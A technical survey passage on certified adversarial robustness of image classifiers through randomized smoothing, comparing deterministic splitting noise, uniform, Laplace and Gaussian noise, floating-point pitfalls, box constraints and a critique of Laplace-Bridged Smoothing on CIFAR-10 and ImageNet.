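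For L1, bounding each class's probability separately would close most of the gap between sampled and exact certificates. Suppose a sampled method with ten classes gets 45,000 votes for A and 20,000 for B out of 100,000. Dividing a failure probability of 0.001 among ten bounds gives a lower bound of about 0.444 for A and an upper bound of about 0.205 for B. The certified radius is then 0.24λ, compared with 0.25λ from exact counting. With 10,000 samples, 1,000 classes and the same vote shares, the radius is 0.21λ, or 0.22λ if the classes are reduced to four groups.

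Levine and Feizi compare DSSN with uniform-noise results that do not use separate bounds. Part of DSSN's advantage therefore comes from a shortcut in the usual sampling procedure, and researchers could drop that shortcut while still using sampling.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi trained DSSN with the same networks, training schedule and 15 noise levels as in their reproduction of the uniform-noise experiments. Each entry in the table is the certified accuracy in percent of the best model at that radius:

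| Noise and training | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 2.5 | r = 3 | r = 3.5 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ordinary | 70.5 | 58.4 | 50.7 | 43.2 | 33.2 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| Uniform, stability | 71.1 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 33.8 | 27.1 |
| DSSN, ordinary | 72.3 | 63.1 | 56.2 | 51.3 | 46.8 | 42.7 | 38.3 | 33.6 |
| DSSN, stability | 71.2 | 61.0 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 39.5 | 36.5 |

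With ordinary noisy training, DSSN's lead grows from 1.7 points at radius 0.5 to 17.6 points at radius 3.5. When each method uses its better form of training, the lead is only 1.2 to 5.7 points up to radius 3.5, and 9.3 points at radius 4.

Stability training improves every uniform-noise result. For DSSN, it lowers certified accuracy at radii below 3 and raises it noticeably only at 3.5 and 4. At radius 4, with σ = 3.5, it adds 2.8 points of certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy from 65.4% to 55.0%. Levine and Feizi do not establish why DSSN benefits less. One possible reason is that DSSN already produces one-sided votes without stability training, which leaves the penalty less to improve.

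Comparing two single models avoids choosing a different noise level for each radius. Among the ordinary DSSN models, the one with σ = 3.5 is the best at all four radii from 2.5 to 4. Its counterpart for uniform noise is the stability-trained model with σ = 2.5. The DSSN model's clean accuracy is 7.9 percentage points higher, and its certified accuracy is 4.1 to 6.5 points higher at these radii.

The best DSSN model used the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, so wider noise might certify more images at large radii. At small radii, extra training data can matter more than the choice of noise. At radius 0.5, Yang and colleagues had reached 74% using uniform noise with unlabelled images or pre-training, compared with 72.3% for DSSN without extra data.

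The random choice of offsets had little effect. Levine and Feizi repeated all the ordinary DSSN training and certification with two other seeds, and the best certified accuracy at each radius stayed within 0.65 points. At radius 1, the three seeds gave 63.1%, 62.7% and 62.8%, although the best noise level σ was different for each seed (1.25, 1.5 or 1.75). Certified accuracy at this radius therefore changes little over this range of σ.

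### Separating the two sources of the gain

DSSN differs from uniform added noise in how it presents the image to the network and in how it counts votes. Splitting noise with independent cuts, certified by sampling, makes it possible to separate these effects. It shares the representation with DSSN and the sampling procedure with uniform noise. Levine and Feizi compared all three methods on CIFAR-10:

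- At σ = 0.15, they performed almost equally. With stability training, uniform noise was slightly ahead of DSSN.
- At intermediate noise levels, DSSN was better than the two sampled methods, which hardly differed.
- At high noise levels, DSSN gained less over independent splitting noise than independent splitting noise gained over uniform noise.

Levine and Feizi conclude that most of the gain comes from exact counting at intermediate noise levels and from the representation at high noise levels.

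The conclusion about exact counting is less certain, because going from independent splitting noise to DSSN changes the counting and also replaces independent cuts with a fixed list of linked patterns. A network trained on at most 3,091 patterns may learn to recognize them, which could improve its votes however those votes are counted. Applying the formula that uses only p_A to DSSN's exact votes would show how much of the gain comes from knowing p_B.

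On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested noise levels of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, with and without stability training, on the 500 images that Cohen and colleagues had used. In their plotted curves, DSSN outperforms uniform noise in all six settings. At high noise levels, stability training appears to lower DSSN's clean accuracy.

The difference between independent splitting noise and DSSN is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, particularly at high noise levels. This is surprising because, with 1,000 classes, more images should have a top class with only a plurality of votes. Levine and Feizi published their code, the certificate data for both datasets and the trained CIFAR-10 models, so other researchers can check how the votes are distributed.

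### The cost of a certificate

At σ = 3.5 on CIFAR-10, DSSN took 0.41 seconds to certify each image and uniform noise took 13.44 seconds, both on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. Almost all of the difference comes from how many times the network runs per image, which is 3,091 for DSSN and about 100,000 for uniform noise. Each run takes about 0.13 milliseconds with either method. Certifying all 10,000 test images takes a little over an hour with DSSN and about 37 hours with uniform noise.

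The number of runs DSSN needs is proportional to λ, at about 883 runs per unit of σ, so it needs 132 runs at σ = 0.15 and 883 at σ = 1. Certifying a radius r takes at least 2qr runs because the lead cannot exceed the total number of votes. For radius 4, that is 2,040 runs even if the vote is unanimous. The number of pixels does not affect the number of runs, although each run takes longer on a larger image.

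The number of runs is also proportional to q. An image with 16-bit colour has 65,535 steps instead of 255, so σ = 3.5 would require about 795,000 runs, far more than sampling usually takes. Placing the cuts on a coarser grid would require fewer runs but weaken the guarantee, because a single fine step across a possible cut could then change a disproportionate share of the vote.

The thirtyfold speed advantage depends on the convention of taking 100,000 samples. With 3,091 samples of uniform noise, a vote share of 0.8 would give a lower bound of about 0.777 and a radius of 0.55λ, compared with 0.59λ for 100,000 samples. Sampled methods could therefore save much of the same time by accepting a moderately smaller radius, though they would still have the 0.001 chance of error for each image.

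More recent work on Gaussian noise also uses fewer samples. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) take 2,000 noisy copies per image as their baseline, about as many as DSSN needs at σ = 2.25, and still consider this too much computation for many uses. They set a threshold on the confidence of an existing network, using a few hundred images for which they compute the more demanding certificate in advance. Certifying a new image then takes one run of the network, plus 50 to choose the label.

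Using fewer runs weakens the guarantee. On average over many future images, at most 5% may be approved even though an attack has changed their prediction, and no individual image has a certificate. On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14, certified accuracy under this guarantee was 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for ordinary sampling. Sending rejected images to the certificate that needs more runs recovers the lost approvals but raises the average to 829 runs. DSSN's certificates have no probability of error, but DSSN cannot reduce the number of runs by allowing one.

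### Inputs that lie between grid values

DSSN's guarantee covers only changes from one valid image file to another. Levine and Feizi consider this a mild restriction, because an altered image with pixel values between the allowed levels cannot be saved as an ordinary file. The restriction matters when an attacker can pass real numbers directly to the network.

In the toy case, raising the first colour value from 1/4 to just above 3/8 crosses the cut at 3/8 and changes the second noisy input. A change of just over half a level therefore has the effect of a whole level. This is the worst case for a clean image on the grid, because crossing each further cut in the same colour value requires a change of another full level. Against changes to arbitrary real values, such an image therefore keeps half of its certified radius.

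The guarantee does not hold if the clean image lies between grid values, because every colour value might then be right next to a cut, and a tiny change could alter many votes. Rounding the image to the grid first does not help much in L1, since it can move each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by up to half a level, or 6.0 in total, which is more than any radius in the table. Systems that resize or otherwise process a picture before classification have to put the values back on the grid after processing, and the certificate then applies to changes in the processed picture, not in the original file.

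### Rounding errors in sampled certificates

Proofs for added noise assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of every addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can produce false certificates. Its simplest example has one input value and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The base classifier subtracts a = 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the noisy value exactly.

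In exact arithmetic, the answer would always be class 1. Floating-point arithmetic keeps only a limited number of digits, so the subtraction and addition sometimes lose the last ones. This almost never happens when the noisy value was produced by adding noise to a. All 100,000 noisy copies of a therefore received class 1, and a simple confidence bound gave a certified radius of 1.26. The usual Clopper-Pearson bound gives 1.9. Only 46% of noisy copies of the input 0 received class 1, so the smoothed prediction there is class 0, even though 0 is only 0.82 from a and therefore within the certified radius.

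The certificate fails because, after rounding, some noisy values can be reached from one input but not from another, so the two sets of values overlap less than the formula assumes. The effect on a single colour value is small. Voráček and Hein found that for most brightness levels at σ = 1, at least 1% of the noisy values could not have come from a particular level one or two steps away. Across half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the chance that all the noisy values could have come from both images is at most 0.99 to the power 1,536, or about 2 in 10 million.

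A base classifier that exploits these digits can make the certificates almost meaningless. Voráček and Hein built one for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, after merging the ten classes into two. Standard smoothing certified every image at an L2 radius of 3, yet each had an adversarial example at a distance of at most 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to pass a certification test on images it knows in advance.

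They found no sign that ordinary networks do this. Their repair rounds the noisy images to a grid and draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and thresholds computed with sufficient precision. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy with an existing network stayed within 0.4 points of the standard procedure's. When all images shared the same noise samples, certification took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure. With new samples for each image, it took 31.7 seconds. In the one-value example, the repaired procedure certifies only 0.6, which is consistent with the change of class at 0.82.

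### Whether DSSN has the same weakness

Voráček and Hein did not test DSSN, but its construction avoids this failure. DSSN uses the colour value only to determine which side of the cut it lies on, then computes the noisy value from the cut without adding anything to the colour value. Two images whose values lie on the same side of every cut therefore produce identical noisy images, even with rounding.

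Standard 32-bit arithmetic is also precise enough for comparing colour values with cuts. A colour value on the grid is always at least 1/510 from a cut, while rounding errors are below one millionth for the numbers involved. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, adding the offsets at large λ could produce errors above 1/510, which might put some cuts in the wrong place. Storing colour values and cuts as whole numbers of half-steps eliminates this problem.

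The proof also requires the base classifier to give the same label whenever it receives the same noisy image. Some graphics-card routines add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the last digits of the network's scores. If two classes are almost tied on a noisy image, the classifier's vote may change even though the input is the same. A strict guarantee therefore requires repeatable routines that compute the same scores for an image regardless of which other images are processed with it.

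Unlike DSSN's certificates, the published certificates for sampled uniform and Laplace noise do not cover rounding errors, because these methods add noise to the colour values. The results would probably change little under a sound procedure, as with Gaussian noise.

### Distances with p below 1

Levine and Feizi later extended exact counting to distances that sum the p-th powers of the changes, with p between 0 and 1. The corresponding Lp distance is this sum raised to the power 1/p. Compared with L1, these distances give small changes more weight relative to large ones. Within an L½ radius of 40, an attacker can change six colour values from 0 to 1, or about 100 values by one grey level. An L1 radius of 6 also allows six complete changes, but it allows 1,530 changes of one level.

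The method varies the distance between cuts at random, which makes the count harder because some distances are more likely than others. Using the same distance for all colour values would allow a weighted count, but it performed poorly. Levine and Feizi instead choose probabilities that are all multiples of 1/B, where B is the number of runs their compute allows. They repeat each outcome in proportion to its probability and link the resulting lists with fixed offsets, as in DSSN.

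An optimization program finds the best such probabilities without exceeding the required curve, so the certificates remain exact. With 1,000 runs, the approximation was within 0.02 of the curve for p = 1/2 and p = 1/3. The experiments used up to 18,000 runs per image for the widest noise.

The obvious alternative is to convert DSSN's L1 certificates to Lp certificates. Because no colour value can change by more than 1, an L1 radius r guarantees an Lp radius of r^(1/p) when r is at least 1. On CIFAR-10 with stability training, the new method certified 42.3% of images at an L½ radius of 40, compared with 28.7% for the converted certificates. At an L⅓ radius of 720, the figures were 20.8% and 6.1%, and the new method's clean accuracy was 14 points higher. On ImageNet, one model with a clean accuracy above 50% certified many of the 500 test images at L½ radii close to 80.

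Levine and Feizi know of no practical attacks that use these distances and present the method as a precaution. They leave deterministic L2 certification at ImageNet scale as an open problem.

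## Certificates that use more than the vote share

The certificates for Laplace, uniform and splitting noise use only the network's vote shares at the clean image. Yang and colleagues proved that the radii of such certificates cannot grow with image size. Researchers have since added three kinds of information: the limited range of colour values, the slope of the vote share, and a linear approximation of the network. The range and the slope give larger proven radii. The linear approximation gives by far the highest reported accuracies, but its radii are not proven for the network itself.

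### A limit that does not grow with the image

For an image with d colour values, the theorem rules out nontrivial certified accuracy at L_p radii beyond the order of

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

For L1 the exponent is 1/2, so the minimum is 1 for any image size. The minimum is also 1 for L2. For L∞, which measures the largest change to any single value, the limit shrinks as 1/√d, by a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. The proof uses cotype, a property of norms that describes how long sums of vectors with random signs must be. It covers every noise distribution, even one that varies arbitrarily from input to input.

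The theorem involves two competing requirements. The noise distributions of nearby inputs must overlap, as in all the certificates above, but those of distant inputs must be distinguishable, since otherwise no base classifier could label the inputs differently.

This conflict limits L1 radii in any dimension. Let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that the noise around x and the noise around y give to the same set of images. Some set U then has probability at least t around y and at most 1 − t around x. If t is at least p_A, a base classifier that returns B on U and A elsewhere gives A at least p_A of the vote at x, but B wins at y. No certificate based on p_A alone can therefore reach y. If t is at least p_A for every y at L1 distance D or more from x, the certified radius must stay below D.

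The 1 in the formula is an order of magnitude in units of such a distance, so the theorem does not conflict with certificates at radius 4. It shows that radii certified from vote shares cannot grow in proportion to the number of values in a picture. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so allowing the same average change per value would require a radius of 196 instead of 4.

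### Attacked images must stay in range

All values of a valid image lie between 0 and 1, and a system can immediately reject any input with values outside this range. The possible attacks are therefore only the points of the L1 ball that lie inside the box [0,1]^d.

Projected gradient descent is an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the most damaging direction and then moves it back into the allowed set. Croce and Hein's *Mind the Box* strengthened this attack by projecting exactly onto the part of the ball inside the box, and showed that earlier papers had overestimated the L1 robustness of their classifiers.

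Certification also benefits from box constraints. Voracek and Hein reported significant gains and have published their code. Voráček's doctoral thesis, *Certified Adversarial Robustness With Domain Constraints* (2025), describes one of its contributions to smoothing more modestly, as better performance "in a certain setting".

An example with a single colour value shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the clean value is 0.3, the noise is uniform with λ = 1, and A has 0.9 of the vote. The ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.8, which would allow values up to 1.1, but a colour value can rise only to 1, a change of 0.7. After that change, the noise intervals around the old and new values still share 1 − 0.7/2 = 0.65 of their length, so A keeps at least 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55 of the vote, and no valid change to this value can alter the prediction.

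If two colour values are both 0.3, an attacker can raise one to 1 and use the rest of the budget to raise the other. Class A keeps its majority while the shared fraction exceeds 3/2 − p_A = 0.6. Raising the first value to 1 reduces the shared fraction to 0.65, and raising the second by 0.154 reduces it to 0.6. The certified radius is therefore 0.854 instead of 0.8.

For a whole image and a whole-number radius r, the worst valid attack changes r values by 1 each, and the prediction is safe if

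(1 − 1/(2λ))^r > 3/2 − p_A.

When λ is large, this allows radii up to about 2λ·ln(1/(3/2 − p_A)). At p_A = 0.8, the limit is 0.71λ, compared with 0.60λ from the ordinary formula. For a unanimous vote, the limit rises from λ to about 1.39λ.

### What the box adds to published results

In Levine and Feizi's repeat of the uniform-noise experiments, the stability-trained model with σ = 2.5 certified 38.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 3, 33.8% at 3.5 and 27.1% at 4. The ordinary formula requires a vote share of 0.962 for radius 4. Inside the box, a share of 0.888 is enough, and the ordinary formula gives that share a radius of 3.36. Every image certified at 3.5 is therefore also safe against all valid changes of size 4. This raises the accuracy at radius 4 from 27.1% to between 33.8% and 38.6% without any new training or sampling.

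This removes most or all of deterministic splitting noise's lead at that radius, where its best model certifies 36.5%. Splitting noise may gain less from the box, because there is no slack to remove when its cuts are suitably linked.

Gaussian noise gains more when no value can change by more than 1. The square of each change is then at most its absolute value, so a valid perturbation of L1 size r has an L2 norm of at most √r. A Gaussian L2 radius R therefore covers all valid perturbations of L1 size below R² whenever R is at least 1. For example, an L2 radius of 2 certifies an L1 radius of 4, twice what directly comparing the norms gives.

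The table shows the vote share needed at σ = 3.5:

| L1 radius | Uniform, without the box | Uniform, with the box | Gaussian, without the box | Gaussian, with the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.716 | 0.657 |
| 3 | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.804 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 0.830 | 0.791 | 0.874 | 0.716 |

Uniform noise needs a smaller majority than Gaussian noise at every radius in the table when the box is ignored. When the box is used, the two need equal majorities at radius 2, and Gaussian noise needs a clearly smaller one at radius 4. The overlap of two cubes shrinks by almost the same proportion with each altered value, while the effective size of a Gaussian shift grows only as the square root of the number of altered values. The comparison assumes equal vote shares, so the higher accuracy of convolutional networks under uniform noise could offset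 part of Gaussian noise's advantage.

The same reasoning helps slightly more for images whose values are near the middle of the range. A value of 0.5 can change by at most 0.5, so an attacker must change eight such values to reach an L1 distance of 4.

### The slope of the vote share

The worst base classifier for Gaussian noise has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, which makes A's vote share fall as steeply as possible for a share of that size. If the measured slope is gentler, the base classifier cannot be this worst case, and the certified radius can be larger. Mohapatra and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*.

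Measuring the slope needs no gradient of the network. For Gaussian noise, the slope of A's vote share with respect to colour value i is

E[ε_i · 1{f(x + ε) = A}] / σ²,

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the base classifier returns A and 0 otherwise. The noisy copies that supply the vote supply this average too. If A wins more often when the noise raises a certain value, raising that value in the clean image will raise A's share.

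Multiplying the slope by σ makes it independent of the noise level. The product is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. For p_A = 0.9 this maximum is 0.175, and only a flat boundary reaches it.

Now suppose the slope is zero in every direction. The worst classifier must then place the rival class equally on both sides, so that A occupies a band centred on the clean image. An attacker who moves towards one side also moves away from the other. With c = Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2), A's share after a move of rσ is

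Φ(c − r) − Φ(−c − r),

and the radius is the point where this falls to one half. The uniform radius is included for comparison:

| p_A | Gaussian, vote share only | Gaussian, slope known to be zero | Uniform, vote share only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03σ | 0.22σ | 0.03σ |
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 0.35σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ | 1.04σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 1.39σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 1.70σ |

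The gain is largest for narrow majorities, where a steep slope would weaken the certificate most. It also puts Gaussian noise ahead of uniform noise in every row, but a slope of exactly zero is the most favourable case for real images, except for some with special structure.

In extreme cases, knowing the slope exactly can increase the certified L1 radius by a factor of √d. Take a flat boundary that depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. At p_A = 0.9 its L2 distance is 1.28σ, but an L1 attacker has to move 71σ to cross it, because changing a single value hardly brings the image closer to the boundary. The vote share alone still certifies only 1.28σ. The slope has its maximum length here, which proves that the boundary is flat, and its direction shows which way the boundary faces, so exact knowledge of the slope would certify the full 71σ. A certificate that uses the slope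 can therefore exceed the limit in the theorem of Yang and colleagues, at least for a classifier this simple and a slope known without error.

### Why L1 certificates gain most from the slope

The slope is estimated from samples, so it has a margin of error. With 100,000 noisy copies, the standard error for each colour value is at most about 0.003 in the units above. A margin that covers all 3,072 values at once, with a failure probability of 0.001, is about 0.016. For the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture it is about 0.018, so image size has little effect on the margin.

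Under Gaussian noise, an L1 attacker does best by changing one value, so only these single-value slopes matter. If all of them are measured as zero and p_A is 0.9, the allowance of 0.016 reduces the radius from 1.64σ to about 1.60σ. This is still a quarter larger than the radius from the vote share alone, and it uses the same runs of the network. A strict certificate must also split its permitted failure probability between the slope and the vote share, which reduces the radius very little.

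General L2 attacks are harder to handle because they can combine small slopes in all directions, which also combines the errors in the estimates of those slopes. On CIFAR-10 the errors add up to an L2 length of about 0.175, as large as the steepest possible slope at p_A = 0.9, so a plain average of the noise vectors cannot be used to tell a flat vote share from the worst case. Mohapatra and colleagues designed separate estimators for the quantities their certificates need. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they reported significant gains in L1 radii and smaller gains in general L2 radii, which is consistent with L2 attacks being harder to handle.

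The experiments improved certificates for Gaussian noise, which had started from lower L1 accuracies than uniform noise. The same method has less potential to improve certificates for uniform noise. The density of uniform noise is constant inside the cube, so all the information about the slope comes from noisy images exactly on the cube's faces, where random samples almost never land.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

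A method from 2026 reports far higher accuracies than any of these. Lin and colleagues call it Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), after an approximation that connects two kinds of probability distribution. The name has nothing to do with Laplace noise. LBS uses a network trained only on clean images. The certified accuracies in percent against L1 changes are:

| Dataset and noise, LBS | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 2.5 | r = 3 |
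|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 84.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 86.1 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 70.5 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 71.6 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 52.5 | 49.9 |

The L1 baselines are PixelDP, the tight Laplace certificate and uniform noise with ordinary training. Deterministic splitting noise and stability training are missing, but including them would not change the ranking, since the best splitting-noise models reach certified accuracies of 72.3% at radius 0.5 and 42.7% at radius 3 on CIFAR-10.

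LBS computes a certificate in five steps:

1. It runs the network once on the clean image. This gives the features, which are the inputs to the last layer, and their Jacobian, the table of how fast each feature changes with each colour value.
2. It treats the features as linear functions of the noise.
3. It treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. The class scores then have a mean, equal to the scores of the clean image, and a covariance that combines the noise with the uncertainty in the weights. LBS takes their distribution to be Gaussian.
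4. The Laplace bridge replaces this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
5. LBS draws 100,000 sets of class probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often the predicted class comes first. A confidence bound on that frequency takes the place of p_A in the usual radius formula.

The draws in step 5 take almost no computation. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, LBS took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 9.8 and 123.5 seconds for standard sampling. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, LBS reduced the time to certify with the compact network SqueezeNet from 690.9 seconds to 1.4. Devices like this gain most because they cannot process many noisy copies in parallel. Deterministic splitting noise is about as fast on CIFAR-10, at 0.41 seconds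 on an older card, though with a different network.

### Which classifier the certificate describes

Lin and colleagues state that LBS preserves the formal guarantee of randomized smoothing, but the guarantee is doubtful even for Gaussian noise. They derive their theory for Gaussian noise and L2, present the L1 results as an additional test, and leave the analysis of other noise to future work.

The smoothing theorem requires the same base classifier to vote on the noisy copies of both x and the attacked image x′. LBS builds a new linear approximation around each input image, so a radius computed at x applies at most to the approximation built at x, not to the one it builds at x′.

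What the radius measures becomes clear with two classes. Let m be A's lead in score over B on the clean image and g the gradient of that lead. If the weights are certain and the bridge introduces no error, the linear model gives A a vote share of

Φ(m/(σ‖g‖₂)).

Putting this into the Gaussian radius formula gives m/‖g‖₂, apart from the confidence margin and a ceiling of about 3.8σ. The lead would reach zero at this distance if it kept falling at its present rate. m/‖g‖₂ is a familiar estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, but a real network's boundary can be much closer.

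A network with one input might return A within 0.1 of the clean value and B everywhere else, with scores that are flat except for steep ramps at the two boundaries. The slope at the clean value is zero, so the linear model predicts that noise has no effect. If the weights are nearly certain, all the draws give A, and LBS certifies a radius of about 3.8 for σ = 1. But the network itself would classify 92% of the noisy copies as B. It also returns B for an input only 0.2 away, and so does LBS, which builds a new linear model at that input.

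### The error bound

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error from step 4, which replaces the distribution of class probabilities implied by the Gaussian scores with a Dirichlet distribution. The bound limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these two distributions, a measure of how much they differ. When the score covariance is small, the bound is proportional to its size. It does not cover errors from the linear approximation in step 2 or the Gaussian assumption in step 3.

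LBS never uses the bound, even for step 4. By a standard inequality, a divergence of κ can change a vote share by up to √(κ/2), so a divergence of 0.02 would require lowering p_A by 0.1 before computing the radius. LBS does not make this correction, and the bound contains a constant that Lin and colleagues do not evaluate.

The proof also assumes a Dirichlet distribution that matches both a given mean and a given covariance. With K classes, a Dirichlet distribution has only K parameters, too few to match both in general, and the algorithm sets them by a different formula. Suppose there are ten classes, A has a score of 3, the others have 0, and all scores have the same variance. The network's own probability for A is 0.69, but the formula gives a Dirichlet distribution with a mean of 0.25 for A, however small the variance is. The formula understates A's lead here, so it would not explain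 inflated radii, and the linear approximation is the more likely cause.

Lin and colleagues defend assuming a small covariance by saying that such cases dominate robustness certification. The uniform results at radius 3 are hard to reconcile with this. Uniform noise can certify radius 3 only if λ exceeds 3, and noise that large moves each colour value by more than 1.5 on average, although the whole range from black to white is 1.

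### Sampled votes from clean-trained networks

The results of Lin and colleagues include a direct check on the estimated vote shares. They also certified clean-trained networks by ordinary sampling, which measures the real votes. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the certified accuracies at L2 radius 0 were:

| Dataset | Sampling, clean-trained network | LBS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 85.4% |
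| ImageNet | 0.4% | 67.0% |

At radius 0, certified accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class has a proven majority. The confidence margin at 100,000 samples is far too small to explain a 77-point difference. If both methods used the same CIFAR-10 network, LBS found majorities for the correct class on most images where the network's real votes had no such majority. The L1 results show the same pattern, with uniform-noise sampling certifying about 10% of CIFAR-10 images at every radius for a clean-trained network, while LBS reports 81% to 86%.

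The high figures therefore cannot count as certified accuracy of the smoothed network. They might describe the classifier that LBS uses, which rarely needs noise to predict. When all the scores have equal variance, LBS returns the class that the original network gives to the clean image. For that classifier, 81% certified accuracy at L1 radius 3 would mean that an ordinary network without any defensive training withstands every attack within that radius on about four out of five images.

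Attacks can test this claim, but Lin and colleagues evaluated only certified accuracy and running time. The L1 attack of Croce and Hein searches exactly the set of valid images within a given L1 distance. A single image within the stated radius that changes LBS's prediction would disprove that certificate, and the share of certified images that the attack breaks would show by how much the reported accuracies are too high.

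## How L1 results compare with Gaussian L2 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On ImageNet, a stability-trained network with uniform noise certifies 55% of images at an L1 radius of 1. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports 54% at an L2 radius of 1 with Gaussian noise. The L2 result covers far more attacks, including all those within an L1 radius of 1, so Gaussian models are direct alternatives to models built for L1.

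### Converting a radius between the norms

For a change δ to an image with d colour values,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d·‖δ‖₂.

The L1 and L2 norms of δ are equal if δ changes a single value, and the L1 norm is √d times the L2 norm if δ changes all d values by the same amount. A perturbation with an L1 norm of at most r therefore has an L2 norm of at most r, so every L2 certificate is also an L1 certificate with the same radius. An L1 certificate of radius r guarantees only an L2 radius of r/√d. Cullen and colleagues give the rule for any pair of norms, which is that an L_p certificate of radius r covers L_q attacks of size up to min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1)·r.

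| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| L2 radius that an L1 radius of 4 guarantees | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| L1 size of an even change with an L2 norm of 1 | 55 | 388 |

An attacker can shift every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6 grey levels within an L2 radius of 1, whereas an L1 radius of 1 allows a total change of only 255 levels, enough to shift one value in twelve by one level.

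Converting an L1 radius to an L2 radius loses less for image files, because their pixel values are quantized. Each value can change only by a whole number of grey levels, and a whole number is never larger in size than its square. So ‖δ‖₁ ≤ 255·‖δ‖₂², and an L1 radius r guarantees an L2 radius of √(r/255). For r = 4 this is 0.125 at any image size, twelve times the general guarantee for ImageNet. It is still well below the L2 radii in most Gaussian tables, which start at 0.25 or 0.5.

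### Gaussian results from 2019 to 2024

In 2019, Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv, which trains on images altered to mislead the smoothed classifier. At an L2 radius of 0.5, it raised certified accuracy from Cohen and colleagues' 49% to 56% on ImageNet, and from their 43% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10.

*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) splits the network after its first convolution and adds Gaussian noise to the output of that first part. The rest of the network then has an ordinary Gaussian radius R, measured in the space of these outputs. If the first part stretches distances near the image by at most a factor L, the radius for the image is R/L. For example, R = 0.5 and L = 0.5 give a radius of 1. The bound on L must hold throughout the certified region, so the procedure also limits the radius to the neighbourhood in which it computed L. Training penalizes a large L.

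In Zhong and Tandon's table, their method outperforms earlier ones on CIFAR-10 only at radii 0.75 and 1, where it certifies 53.4% and 43.2%, although they write that it does so at every radius. The best pipeline of Carlini and colleagues does better at 0.25 (79.3% against 71.3%) and at 0.5 (65.5% against 63.2%).

The split design could certify larger radii in L1 than in L2, although the experiments cover only L2. For L1 attacks, the relevant stretch is the largest L2 change in the first part's output per unit of L1 change in its input. For a linear layer, this is the largest L2 norm of any column of the weight matrix, which never exceeds the stretch from L2 to L2.

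### Removing the noise before classification

In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues smoothed an existing classifier without retraining it on noisy images, by training a denoiser and placing it in front of the classifier. The smoothing theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier. On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy was only 33% at radius 0.5, well below that of networks trained on noisy images.

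Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover clean images from copies mixed with Gaussian noise. The procedure for each noisy copy is:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the image x.
2. Find the matching step t of the diffusion model. At step t, its training images have the form √α_t·x + √(1 − α_t)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The proportions match when σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.
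3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t and run the denoiser once, which gives an estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify this estimate with an ordinary network and count the vote.

Diffusion models represent colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the usual scale from 0 to 1. A noise level of 0.5 therefore becomes 1 on the model's scale, which gives α_t = 1/2.

Image generation normally takes hundreds of denoising steps, each of which adds a little new noise. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step gives higher accuracy here. They suggest that the first step already uses all the information the noisy image contains about the original, so further steps can only lose information. A single step also keeps the amount of computation manageable, although it is still large. Their CIFAR-10 pipeline processes 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so 100,000 noisy copies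 take about two minutes.

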